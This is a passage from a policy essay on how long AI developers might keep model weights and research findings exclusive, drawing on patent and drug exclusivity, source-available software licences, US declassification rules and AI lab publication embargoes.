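Access also varies by task. OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced hacking help, such as ways round a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them under ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers only at the higher access level, completed 95%. A defender could therefore have the access needed to investigate an attack but not to test whether it would work again. Substitutes are also partial, since GLM-5.2 was adequate for reading Hugging Face's logs but trailed the best closed models in long simulated attacks. Each important task therefore needs its own λS, λD and μ.

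The choice between releasing and withholding weights depends most on how permanent harm is treated. Commey treats it as a one-time expected loss of 0.38 units for open weights with safeguards and zero for controlled access. With the other starting values unchanged, immediate release with safeguards scores −1.112 and controlled access scores −1.459, so release ranks higher. Raising the expected loss from permanent harm under release to about 0.73, less than double, would reverse the ranking. Nobody knows the right figure, and it might be many times higher for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

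The defender-first window has the best score with the starting values, −1.067, but part of its advantage comes from the discount rate. At 35% a year, postponing release by one year reduces the weight the model gives to permanent harm by about 30%, even if the same harm happens a year later. This is reasonable if defenders use the year to make the harm less likely, but the model already counts their protection separately. Someone who cares as much about a catastrophe in 2029 as about one in 2028 would score the window less favorably.

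## How long should exclusivity last?

Developers also want delays to protect their income. Lawmakers have far more experience with this purpose than with keeping AI capabilities from attackers. Patents, drug exclusivity and some software licences all prevent others from copying a company's product for a set period, usually between two and twenty years. An AI model can lose its lead in months, so those lengths don't suit AI, but much of the reasoning behind them still applies.

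### The patent bargain in reverse

To get a patent, an inventor must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. In return, the government lets the inventor stop others from making, using or selling it. Patent offices usually publish the application about 18 months after filing, with exceptions such as secrecy orders on inventions with military uses. A US patent expires 20 years after filing, according to *Frequently Asked Questions on Patents and Exclusivity* from the FDA, the US medicines regulator. Rivals therefore have more than 18 years to study the invention, look for another way to do the same thing, and prepare to sell copies when the patent expires.

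A developer that delays releasing its weights reverses this order. If Larkfield launches a hosted model in August 2027 and publishes the weights a year later, secrecy protects the model during that year, and disclosure comes last. But Larkfield can do nothing if another company trains an equally good model in November, whereas a patent holder can sue a rival who came up with the same invention independently.

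When Larkfield's year ends, the public gets nothing unless Larkfield hands over the weights, whereas an inventor doesn't have to do anything when a patent expires because the explanation has been public for years. During Larkfield's year, rivals learn little from its work and may spend money repeating it.

It is still better to keep dangerous weights secret first and publish them later, because the right to sue does little to stop a criminal or a foreign state. But if Larkfield only wants to protect its sales, it could publish the weights immediately and rely on the law to stop competitors from selling them. A developer that asks for a period of secrecy on commercial grounds therefore has to explain why a licence wouldn't be enough.

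### Incentives and monopoly

The economist William Nordhaus set out the standard analysis of patent length in 1969. A longer term makes more inventions profitable, but it also lets inventors charge monopoly prices for longer, including for inventions they would have made anyway. Each extra year encourages less new invention than the one before, partly because investors care less about distant income. The best term is reached when the benefit of another year's incentive equals the harm of another year's monopoly.

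Durvasula and Ouellette, in *Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race*, apply similar reasoning to drugs. A company spends *c* on development, succeeds with probability *p*, and then earns a profit of π a year while it has exclusivity. It develops the drug only if the exclusivity period *t* is at least *c*/(*p*π). Meanwhile, society loses a fraction δ of the drug's annual value *v* in each year of exclusivity, because some patients can't afford the monopoly price. If the drug is useful for *T* years, its expected net benefit to society is

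*W* = *p* × *v* × (*T* − δ*t*) − *c*

They illustrate this with four hypothetical drugs, each with a 10% chance of success, a useful life of 20 years and a δ of 30%. The table adds the net benefit under two possible terms. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Drug | Value per year | Profit per year | Development cost | Shortest profitable term | Net benefit, 10-year term | Net benefit, 12-year term |
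|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,500 | 800 | 300 | 3.75 years | 14,150 | 13,640 |
| B | 3,600 | 500 | 600 | 12 years | 0 (not developed) | 5,304 |
| C | 500 | 750 | 200 | 2.7 years | 650 | 620 |
| D | 200 | 800 | 400 | 5 years | −60 | −72 |

Two extra years of exclusivity reduce the value of drugs A, C and D to society by $552 million in total, but they also lead a company to develop drug B, which is worth almost ten times as much. Without B, the shorter term would be better. A company would profit from drug D even though society would be better off if nobody developed it.

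These drugs stay useful for 20 years, so a 12-year term leaves eight years of cheap supply. If an AI model is useful for two years, a two-year term would give the public the weights when few people still wanted them, much as happened with Grok 2.

Nordhaus's analysis treats each invention separately. Suzanne Scotchmer and other economists later objected that inventions build on one another. If the second inventor needs the first one's permission, strong protection for the first inventor discourages the second. Drug exclusivity largely avoids this problem. Durvasula and Ouellette point out that it typically blocks only equivalent drugs, while a patent can also block improvements.

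Secret weights fall somewhere in between. Anyone may build a better model than Larkfield's from scratch, but nobody outside the company can examine its model's internal workings or adapt a copy without Larkfield's help. The delay therefore mainly hurts researchers and companies that adapt existing models. They can lose a lot in a year, because major model generations often arrive only six to nine months apart (Jamison and Yu, *Competing for the Future of AI*, 2026).

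### How much of a model's revenue a delay protects

Suppose that a model's revenue is highest on launch day and then falls at a constant rate *d*, and that the developer discounts future income at a rate *r*. The share of the model's lifetime revenue that the developer earns by time *T*, measured in years and in present value, is

Share = 1 − e^(−(*r* + *d*)*T*)

If revenue halves every six months, *d* is about 1.39. With a discount rate of 10%, Larkfield would earn about 52% of the model's lifetime revenue in six months, 77% in a year and 95% in two years. These inputs are illustrative. Developers rarely say how much each model earns, and the time between model generations gives only a rough idea of how fast revenue falls. The table shows how much the results depend on the assumed rate of decline.

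| Revenue halves every | Earned in 6 months | Earned in 1 year | Earned in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 76% | 94% | More than 99% |
| 6 months | 52% | 77% | 95% |
| 12 months | 33% | 55% | 80% |
| 24 months | 20% | 36% | 59% |

The discount rate hardly matters over such short periods. Even with a rate of zero, Larkfield would earn 75% of the revenue in the first year if revenue halves every six months.

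The same formula gives the shortest delay that would let Larkfield recover its costs. Suppose it spends $600 million on a model, expects $1 billion in lifetime revenue after paying for the computers that run it, and would earn nothing once the weights were public. It would need to collect 60% of that revenue before publishing the weights, which takes nearly eight months if revenue halves every six. If the model cost $800 million, Larkfield would need nearly 14 months.

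Publication would rarely end all revenue, however, because many customers would keep paying Larkfield to run the model. On this count, the calculation overstates the delay Larkfield needs. But new products usually take time to find customers, which biases the calculation toward too short a delay. If revenue rises for three months before it starts to fall, Larkfield earns less in its first six months than the formula implies.

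The formula also leaves out the effect on Larkfield's next model. After a year, the old model has about $226 million in revenue still to come, and publication might cost Larkfield half of that, or $113 million. Suppose the next model is expected to earn $3 billion over its lifetime, and 5% of that would come from customers who would settle for the old model if it were free. Larkfield then loses another $150 million, more than it loses on the old model.

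Publication also reveals methods. Competitors can study the model's architecture, and they can train their own models on its answers without a hosted service to limit or block them. A developer may therefore have a commercial reason to withhold a model that no longer earns money.

Six months to a year of exclusivity seems roughly long enough for a general-purpose model whose revenue halves every six months, if publication does little damage to its successor. A second year would protect only another 18% of the revenue. It would not protect Larkfield from rivals either, since by most estimates from 2026, open models catch up within two to eight months. Specialised models may need longer. Hospitals might take a year to test a medical model before buying it and then use it for several more years, so its developer would earn most of its income late.

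### Data exclusivity for drugs

Before a company can sell a new drug, it has to give the regulator its trial results. A generic manufacturer can rely on those results instead of repeating the trials if it shows that its product is equivalent. Data exclusivity prevents generic manufacturers from relying on the original results for a set number of years. It is separate from patent protection, although the two often overlap. According to the FDA, exclusivity begins when the agency approves a drug, while a patent can begin or end at any time.

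The US period depends on the kind of drug. A new chemical drug gets five years, and an "orphan" drug, which treats a rare disease, gets seven. Biologics, which come from living organisms, get twelve. A company that runs a new clinical study to support a change to an existing drug can get three years, and studies in children add six months to existing protection. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Exclusivity Reform in the 115th Congress* counted 16 such exclusivities.

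The EU currently gives most new drugs eight years of data protection, followed by two years of market protection, when a generic maker may apply for approval but not sell its product. An important new use for the drug adds a year. EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) reports that the European Parliament gave final approval to a reform of these rules on 25 November. The reform enters into force on 23 December 2026, and most of its provisions apply from December 2028.

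The reform cuts market protection to one year but lets companies earn the second year back. Sidley's *EU Pharma Package* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the text negotiators had agreed on, describes several ways to earn it. A drug qualifies if it meets an unmet medical need. A drug with a new active substance can also qualify if, for example, its maker runs trials comparing it with existing treatments and applies early for EU approval.

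| Type of drug | US | EU before the reform | EU after the reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical drug | 5 years | 10 years, or 11 with an important new use | 9 years, rising to 11 if it meets all the conditions |
| Biologic | 12 years | Same as above | Same as above |
| Orphan drug | 7 years | 10 years, about 11 in practice | 9 years, or 11 for a breakthrough, before extensions |

European lawmakers are thus offering extra time in return for evidence that a company might not otherwise produce. They could do the same with AI, for instance by giving Larkfield three more months if it let independent testers compare its model with rival products. The reform also removes a company's market protection in an EU country if that country asks it to supply a protected drug and it fails to do so within three years, for reasons within its control. The AI equivalent would be to end Larkfield's exclusivity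 early if it stopped offering the hosted model.

The reform's transferable voucher is a less promising model. A company that develops an important new antibiotic can win an extra year of protection and sell it to another company for use on a different drug. This rewards work that society needs, but patients who take the second drug pay for it through higher prices. The reform limits this cost by allowing only five vouchers and excluding drugs with very high sales.

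Data exclusivity differs from delayed disclosure in that nobody has to publish anything when it ends. According to the Council of the EU's *The pharma package*, other companies can then "use the data to make generics", but they do so through the regulator and don't need to read the full trial records. The original company can't prevent this by refusing to cooperate, because the regulator already has the data and begins to approve copies. Larkfield's rivals, by contrast, can't use its weights until they have the file. Unless someone else holds a copy, Larkfield has to hand it over, and a law forcing it to might have to provide compensation.

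### How drug companies extend their exclusivity

Drug companies often get more patents after patenting a drug's main ingredient, for example on a new coating or dose. Critics call this "evergreening" when the later patents prolong the drug's protection. They call many overlapping patents a "thicket", because a generic maker has to get past each one. Companies can also move patients to a slightly altered version of a drug before copies of the old one arrive, which is known as product hopping. IGBA (2025), a trade association for generic manufacturers, adds pricing strategies and misuse of regulatory procedures to these tactics, though its members profit when exclusivity ends sooner.

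Durvasula and Ouellette compare two drugs for lung conditions. The FDA approved the asthma drug Singulair in 1998. Singulair had one patent, and the FDA approved a generic about 14 years later, on the day the patent expired. Esbriet, approved in 2014, eventually had 20 patents that would have given it nearly 19 years of protection, but a generic maker challenged them and began selling its version after eight years.

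Among chemical drugs approved between 1985 and 2014, the number of patents per drug rose sharply, but the average time without generic competition barely changed. Brand-name and generic companies both spent more on litigation, and their efforts roughly cancelled out. Durvasula and Ouellette estimate that this litigation cost $2 billion to $4 billion a year by the mid-2010s. The time without competition varied widely, from more than 20 years for 60 of the drugs to less than seven for 121.

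This stability partly supports Lietzan's argument in *Evergreening's Empirical Chasm* that the evidence doesn't justify the usual complaints about evergreening. But in *Unveiling the Patent Landscape of Biologic Drugs*, Frakes and Wasserman (2026) found more patent thickets and more evergreening among biologics than among chemical drugs. They matched more than 11,500 patents to all 515 FDA-approved biologics, or about 22 each, and found an effective patent life of close to 19 years for biologics without competition from copies. Extra patents thus seem to add little time for the average chemical drug but considerably more for biologics, where they deter copies more effectively.

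AI developers could extend a term even more easily, because they update hosted models so often. If every update started a new term, Larkfield could release version 1.1 in month eleven and owe nobody the weights of the model people were using. Or it could move its customers to version 2 shortly before publishing version 1.

The EU reform addresses a similar problem with orphan drugs. Until now, each new rare disease that a drug treats could bring a separate ten-year exclusivity period. Under the new rules, Sidley explains, one period covers the whole product, and extra uses can add at most two years. A rule for weights could likewise set one period that starts when a model first launches and covers its later updates. Larkfield might then call a minor update a new model, so someone would have to decide how much retraining makes a model new.

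### Software licences that open on a date

Some software companies write an end date for exclusivity into the licence. The database company MariaDB created the best-known example, the Business Source License. A company that uses it publishes its source code immediately, and anyone may read, change and test the code. Using the code in a working business may require payment, depending on the company's terms. Each version automatically moves to an ordinary open-source licence on a stated date, no later than four years after its release.

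HashiCorp adopted this licence in 2023 for Terraform, a popular tool for managing cloud computers, and set the delay at four years. The change mainly restricted companies that sold competing products. Some of them objected and continued developing the last fully open version under the name OpenTofu, so customers soon had a free substitute. The same year, the software company Sentry introduced a similar licence, the Functional Source License, which makes each version fully open after two years.

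These licences follow the same order as a patent, with disclosure first and legal protection until a set date. The licence then converts without the company having to do anything. The company can choose a different licence for future versions, but it can't cancel the conversion of versions it has already published, and they will convert even if it goes bankrupt. If xAI had published Grok 3 under such a licence in February 2025, the conversion would not have depended on Musk keeping his promise.

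Larkfield could do the same with weights by publishing them at launch under a licence that bars competing commercial services for a year. Researchers could study the model immediately, and Larkfield would keep most of the business customers who obey licences. But the safety benefit of waiting would disappear, because attackers could download the weights on the first day. The commercial protection might also be weaker than for software. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers weights, and without copyright a licence may bind only people who agreed to it.

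The usual software terms would also be far too long for AI. If OpenAI had launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with a four-year timer on the underlying model, the model would have become open only at the end of November 2026. Old software can keep doing the same job for years, but by the time this model opened, people could download far better ones for free.

### Why developers open their models

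A voluntary delay makes sense only if the developer has a reason to publish eventually. Jamison and Yu looked for such a reason in data on 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba (Qwen). For each month from July 2023 to October 2025, they counted how many developers on Hugging Face built on each model. They also scored each model's openness on six measures, including its licence and how much its maker disclosed about the training data.

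They estimate that the immediate benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs, so the companies must have expected most of the return to come later. Outsiders who adapt a model find faults and publish techniques and data that its owner can use in the next one. In their estimates, 100 additional developers were associated with a rise of 0.05 in the quality of the next model, on a scale from 0 to 1 where the typical model in the sample scored 0.17. The effect would be large, but the estimate rests on only 62 pairs of successive models and is barely distinguishable from chance.

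The cost estimate is also fragile. To calculate the costs of openness, Jamison and Yu assumed a value of 2.5 for the immediate benefit a company gets from each adopter. They then used those costs to estimate the same benefit and got 0.03. They tried repeating the calculation until the two figures agreed, but the results did not converge. Every model in the sample also already had public weights, so the study compares more and less permissive releases and provides little direct evidence on whether to release weights at all.

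Its results for stronger models are more useful here. Greater openness went with more adoption for weak models, but this association weakened as quality rose and turned negative at a quality score of about 0.43. Jamison and Yu suggest this is because strong models need so much hardware that fewer people can run them even when allowed to.

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from theory in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*. In their model, one company builds a general-purpose AI model and decides how open to make it, and another adapts it for a particular use. The owner of a weak AI model gains by opening it partly, because the second company will then improve it and increase the revenue they share, but the owner of an already strong one can earn more by keeping it closed and charging for access.

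Models become weaker relative to their competitors as they age, which may be why xAI and Meta waited until they had a newer model before they published an old one. By then, an old model earns less from paid access, and its owner may gain more from outside improvements. But outsiders also lose interest as better open models appear. If a developer waits until it has collected nearly all of a model's revenue, nobody may want to build on the model, and the developer would lose the main benefit that Jamison and Yu identify.

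### Who gains from a late release?

New companies that build applications seem to gain the most from delayed release, since they get a capable model without paying to train it. The benefit depends on which other models they can download when it is released. If Larkfield publishes after six months, its model might still be the best available for some tasks. After a year, it would usually be one of several similar models.

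A rule that forces the leading companies to publish old models could help start-ups that use AI but hurt those that train and sell their own models. Suppose a start-up's best model is about as good as the one Larkfield launched a year ago. When Larkfield gives that model away, the start-up's customers have little reason to keep paying, while Larkfield still has a better model to sell.

A single fixed term also favours companies that replace their models quickly. If a large developer's revenue from each model halves every three months, a one-year delay lets it collect 94% of the model's lifetime revenue before publication. A small company with a specialised model whose revenue halves every two years would collect 29%. Exempting small companies or setting a longer term for models that stay in use for years would reduce this problem.

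Cloud companies are the most likely to benefit however long exclusivity lasts, because they can charge for running models they didn't pay to train. Alibaba both develops models and sells cloud computing, and in Jamison and Yu's comparison of four companies, only its Qwen models showed a clear short-term gain from openness. Hosting revenue may explain that gain, but the study didn't isolate the effect of Alibaba's cloud business.

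A developer without a large cloud business has good reason to restrict commercial hosting in its licence, because this protects its income after publication. But small businesses would then have to buy their own hardware or keep paying the developer. If several cloud companies could host the model, they would compete on price. The licence terms may therefore matter as much to small businesses as whether they wait six months or twelve.

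The effect on investment is harder to predict, because nobody has observed a compulsory delay. If a model's revenue falls quickly, publication after a year would remove only a small part of the reward for training it. But counting the delay from public launch would make launching less attractive. A developer could respond by keeping its best model for internal use and selling the public a weaker version.

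## Can secrecy about research expire on schedule?

Research findings are harder to release on a schedule than model weights, which a developer can publish by uploading a file. Findings are spread across papers, code, internal notes and people's memories, and someone usually wants to check them all first. The US government has had this problem with its own secrets for decades, and its records show fairly clearly which parts of scheduled release work.

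### How a government secret expires

The main rules are in *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in 2009 and which was still in force in August 2026. When officials classify a document, they must name a date or event for its release, based on how long they expect the information to stay sensitive.

Suppose an official classifies a memo about a new radar in March 2027. If the military plans to retire the radar in 2032, she can make its retirement the event that ends the classification. If she can't tell how long the secret will matter, the memo is declassified in March 2037, or up to 15 years later if she thinks it needs the extra time. Records of permanent historical value are declassified at the end of the year in which they turn 25, even if nobody has read them, unless the agency has an exemption.

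| When | What happens if nobody acts | What it takes to keep the memo secret |
|---|---|---|
| The date or event chosen at the start | It opens | A new decision that it still meets the standards, for up to 25 years in all |
| 25 years (end of 2052) | It opens | An exemption in one of nine categories, requested a year ahead |
| 50 years (end of 2077) | It opens | A human source, a key design concept for a weapon of mass destruction, or an extraordinary case |
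| 75 years (end of 2102) | It opens | A further exemption with formal approval |
| Whenever someone asks for a review | It stays secret | The agency's refusal or silence |

The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) approves or rejects the exemptions. Its members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, the intelligence director's office and the White House. An agency can appeal the panel's decision only to the president. Exemptions become rarer as records age. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the system, lists 32 agencies and parts of agencies that may exempt records at 25 years, but only seven, including the US Mint, that may do so at 75 (ISOO, 2026).

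### Who has to do the work

Before 1995, an old document generally stayed secret until its agency paid someone to review it. President Clinton's order of that year introduced automatic declassification after 25 years, so an agency now has to spend money to keep an old document secret. The Information Security Oversight Office's *1997 Report to the President* (1998) says this "reverses the resource burden". By the office's count, agencies declassified an average of 12.6 million pages a year from 1980 to 1994, then 196 million in the 1996 fiscal year and 204 million in 1997.

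Much of that surge probably came from a backlog of paper built up over decades. By 2007 the annual total had fallen to 37 million pages, still about three times the old average. Scrutiny of exemptions had a clearer effect. Sixteen agencies asked to exempt whole series of files, and when ISOO examined the requests, six withdrew theirs and ten narrowed them.

Slow reviews then weakened the deadline for declassifying records. Some agencies refused to open any document, whatever its age or subject, until several people had read it line by line. Many documents also contained secrets from several agencies, each of which wanted its own review. Clinton and then George W. Bush postponed the first deadline from April 2000 to the end of 2006. David (2007), in *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back*, judged the results mixed because agencies opened a fairly large share of the records they reviewed but exempted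 many high-level documents. Readers also had trouble obtaining declassified records.

The US Information Security Oversight Office observed in 1997 that releasing documents at 25 years, rather than later, led to more reviews, more requests for exemptions and higher costs. A timer for AI research would expire after months, when far more of the material would still be sensitive, so these problems would probably be much worse.

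To deal with one cause of delay, Obama's order gives an agency a year to answer when the National Declassification Center sends it a record for review. If the agency misses the deadline, its secrets in the record are declassified automatically. The center began with a backlog of about 357 million pages and had assessed 80% of it by August 2013, according to Government Executive's *Archives on Schedule in Declassification Push* (2013).

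Recent performance is hard to judge because page totals are missing. The National Archives reported that agencies reviewed 102 million pages in 2016 and declassified 44 million (43%). In 2017 they reviewed about 84 million under the main programme and declassified 55%. The next annual report left out the page counts. Unredacted's *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019) criticised the omission, and ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) still has no government-wide total. It does put the workforce at the equivalent of 1,384 full-time staff, of whom 390 work on automatic declassification.

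ISOO also stopped publishing the number of new secrets after 2017 because the agencies' data were too poor, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* explains. In 2017, officials made 58,501 original classification decisions, and other staff applied such decisions 49 million times in new documents. A new document normally takes the latest release date among its sources, so one overcautious date can carry over to many later documents.

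### Where silence keeps the secret

Anyone can ask an agency to review a particular classified document before its scheduled declassification date, and can eventually appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). The panel has been far too slow to decide these appeals. The table combines figures from ISCAP (2019) with the Information Security Oversight Office's (ISOO) figures for 2024.

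| Fiscal year | Appeals received | Appeals decided | Appeals waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 87 | 49 | 221 |
| 2018 | 106 | 37 | 1,250 |
| 2019 | 60 | 24 | 1,286 |
| 2024 | 34 | 14 | About 1,200 |

In 2024 the panel also closed 44 invalid or withdrawn appeals without a decision, so the queue shrank by 24. At that rate, clearing the queue would take 50 years. Appeals routinely wait more than a decade, according to LLRX's *Unlocking History*.

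ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) reports that more than half of the waiting appeals exist because an agency missed its own deadline to answer. An agency that ignores a request keeps its information secret, though it would lose that secrecy if it ignored a referral from the declassification center. In August 2026 ISOO introduced new procedures that let the panel send neglected cases back to the agencies and settle many similar appeals with one ruling. The shared rulings should help, but sending a case back may only restart the wait, since the agency still faces no penalty for failing to answer.

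Between 1996 and 2019, the panel ruled on 3,168 documents. It declassified 32% in full and 43% in part, and kept the remaining 25% entirely secret. Agencies therefore keep many documents secret for longer than officials from across the government think necessary. But these figures don't establish that three quarters of all secrets are unjustified, because people tend to appeal when they have a strong case.

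Declassification can be slow even when the public interest is obvious, as with the records of the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. In its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026), the Public Interest Declassification Board asks for the release of a 7,000-word intelligence summary and 17 interview records, which the commission had wanted opened. Congress had already passed a law on 9/11 information, but it told the intelligence director to declassify it "appropriately", as the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) notes, which left the decision with the executive. The interview with President Bush and Vice President Cheney was released in 2022. Those with Condoleezza Rice and the former CIA director George Tenet were still awaiting release in September 2026, according to *Declassifying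 High-Priority 9/11 Records* (brogers, 2026), a post on the board's blog.

Removing reviews may reduce delays more than making reviews faster. Since June 2026, a waiver announced by ISOO (2026) has let agencies release most information from 2006 or earlier without first asking the State Department. AI can help with the remaining reviews. By June 2024, the State Department had used it to help review 450,000 diplomatic cables, more than its staff could have handled alone.

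### Secrets with no expiry date

Obama's order covers information that the government owns, produces or controls. Two older systems also cover private research, so they are closer to an AI company's situation.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, Restricted Data means information about designing nuclear weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate energy. It is secret from the moment someone produces it, without any official decision, and the secrecy has no expiry date. The Department of Energy must keep the data under review and can release what no longer poses an undue risk.

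Even this rule can't stop people from working out secret facts for themselves. In 1979 the US government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had relied on published material and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, and the article came out that November.

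If a defence agency tells the patent office that publishing an application would harm national security, the office issues a secrecy order, which withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. In peacetime an order lasts at most a year, but the office has to renew it whenever the agency says the national interest still requires secrecy. Roughly 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, according to figures the Federation of American Scientists obtained from the patent office. The cryptographer William Friedman applied for one patent in 1933, and the office issued it in 2000, three decades after his death.

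| | Executive Order 13526 | Restricted Data | Patent secrecy order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose information | The government's | Anyone's | A patent applicant's |
| Length | Usually up to 25 years | No limit | One year |
| If nobody acts | It opens | It stays secret | The order lapses |
| Who can prolong it | The agency, if the panel agrees | Nobody needs to | The agency alone, though the inventor can appeal |

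A patent secrecy order has by far the shortest term, but the agency that wants secrecy can keep renewing it. Who may renew a delay can therefore matter more than its initial length.

### Does publishing AI research make people safer?

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good, because more people can use each discovery and build on it. He worries most about the period when developers are close to building very advanced AI. Suppose the leading company is nine months ahead and needs six of those months to make its system safe. If rivals can read its research and its lead shrinks to three months, the company can't finish the safety work without being overtaken.

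Bostrom therefore separates kinds of openness. Being open about safety methods and a developer's goals looks good in both the short and the long term. Sharing source code and scientific results may make the race closer, and disclosing capabilities might too, though he is less sure of that. He adds that the answer depends partly on values, because someone who cares mostly about people alive today has more reason to want fast progress than someone who gives equal weight to future generations.

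A publication delay can preserve some of the leading company's lead, but the company could use all nine months to build a stronger system instead of working on safety. Bostrom's argument supports secrecy only if that company is willing to slow down.

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), consider individual findings and their potential for misuse. They argue that how much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they have the skill to use it. The same factors affect how much it helps defenders, but publication can also prompt defenders to look for a fix. How much that helps depends on whether a fix exists, who will pay for the work, and how easily the fix can spread.

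Suppose researchers discover how to copy a person's voice from three seconds of audio. A few months' private warning would help banks that identify customers by voice switch to another method. Families who get a call from someone imitating a grandson have no equivalent fix, and a year's delay would leave most of them just as easy to fool. Publicity might protect them better than secrecy, by making them suspicious of such calls.

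Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against simply copying the norms of software security, where disclosure often favours defenders because vendors can patch the flaw. Many uses of AI exploit people or institutions, which change slowly.

### What the laboratories now hold back

AI companies published much of their best work until the early 2020s. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a public paper in 2017. But in March 2023, OpenAI left GPT-4's size, training compute and methods out of its technical report on the model, citing competition and safety.

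Google DeepMind's six-month embargo covers "strategic" papers about generative AI, Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the *Financial Times* in April 2025. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. A current researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now. A person close to DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year, and that the rules spared researchers from working on papers the company would never approve.

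Under DeepMind's embargo, a researcher has to argue for publication, whereas under Obama's order an American agency has to argue for keeping a 25-year-old document secret. Nothing in the reports suggests that DeepMind automatically releases a paper when the six-month embargo ends. Obama's order also forbids officials to classify information to restrain competition or avoid embarrassment, two of the motives that former employees attributed to DeepMind. A private company is entitled to trade secrets, but if it defends an embargo on safety grounds, outsiders could reasonably ask it to meet the same standard.

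DeepMind has kept at least one promise to publish later. In May 2024 it published a paper in *Nature* on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins and the molecules that attach to them, but did not release the code. Scientists protested that they could not check the work, and the company promised to release the code within six months. It did so on 11 November, and let academics apply for the weights. By September, however, Baidu and the start-up Chai Discovery had released similar models.

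Other laboratories have become more cautious. The Information reported in October 2025 that Meta had added another review before its long-standing research group, FAIR, could publish, and that FAIR's founder, Yann LeCun, had considered resigning partly for this reason. In November 2026 Anthropic redacted evidence about its research speed from an outside evaluator's report because the evidence could help competitors. DeepSeek has been more open. It published the training method for its R1 model at launch in January 2025, and that September it reported in *Nature* that the last stage of training had cost $294,000.

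### Anthropic's training figures

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates of the computing power used had typically been too high. He attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, though he still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

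For a model launched early in the year, the public learned this perhaps ten months late. The delay mattered because lawmakers use the amount of computing used in training to decide which models need oversight. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A developer that has trained one such model can fall under the law, so the figures don't put Anthropic outside it. But a rule that applied that threshold to each model separately would have missed most of the 2026 Claude models, and anyone drafting such a rule from the public estimates could not have known that.

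The disclosure probably did Anthropic little harm. An upper limit on computing reveals that better methods exist without describing them, although it may encourage rivals to look harder. Anthropic could have told regulators the figure when it launched each model and told the public a few months later. It had not promised to publish, so it chose the date itself.

The methods are worth much more than the total. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that knew none of the last six months' improvements would need 1.7 times as much computing to match the leader. If the halving time is now four months, the rival would need 2.8 times as much. Real rivals make many improvements themselves, so an embargo gives the leader a smaller advantage.

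### Which findings should wait?

An official who sets a release date is predicting when a secret will stop being dangerous. That prediction is reasonable for a radar the military will retire, or for a training method competitors will soon surpass. But instructions for making a deadly virus remain dangerous, and may become more so as laboratory equipment gets cheaper.

| Finding | When to publish | What could change the date |
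|---|---|---|
| Safety methods and warnings of new dangers | At once | Only the details that would directly help an attacker |
| Training computing and similar facts | To regulators at launch, to the public within months | A specific risk that an outside reviewer accepts |
| Efficiency gains and training methods | After about three to six months | Earlier if someone else publishes them |
| Flaws that a known company can repair | After the repair, or after a fixed number of weeks | Attacks already under way |
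| Instructions for mass harm | No date | A positive decision that the danger has passed |

Safety methods have the strongest case for immediate publication, because they protect people only if developers use them, including developers who are behind. But safety research overlaps with capabilities research. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems from human preferences, partly as work on safety, and the technique later helped turn language models into commercial chatbots. A company could truthfully call such a method a capability in order to keep it secret, or call a new capability safety research to draw attention to it.

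Whether to delay publishing efficiency gains is harder to judge, because they let small companies and universities do more with the same chips but also let malicious groups train or adapt models more cheaply. A short delay gives defenders some time to prepare, but it gives the developer a commercial advantage even if defenders don't use that time. That advantage is a good reason to require an outside reviewer's consent for any extension, and to publish if the reviewer doesn't answer.

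For instructions that could kill thousands of people, the nuclear approach is better than a timer. But officials may use it to keep harmless material secret indefinitely, so the category has to be very narrow. Separating useful science from dangerous detail is also difficult. In December 2011, a US advisory board recommended that two papers on making bird flu spread between mammals leave out their methods. It reversed itself in March 2012, after the research teams had revised the papers and officials had found no workable way to give the details only to the scientists who needed them. Both papers came out in full by June.

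### What science loses, and what others rediscover

Even a short restriction can do lasting harm to research. The company Celera sequenced part of the human genome before the public genome project did and charged commercial users for the data. It lost control over each gene's data when the public project sequenced that gene, within about two years. Heidi Williams found in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013) that these genes later attracted 20% to 30% less research and product development than comparable genes that had been public from the start. Academics could use Celera's data for non-commercial work, so complete secrecy might have done more damage.

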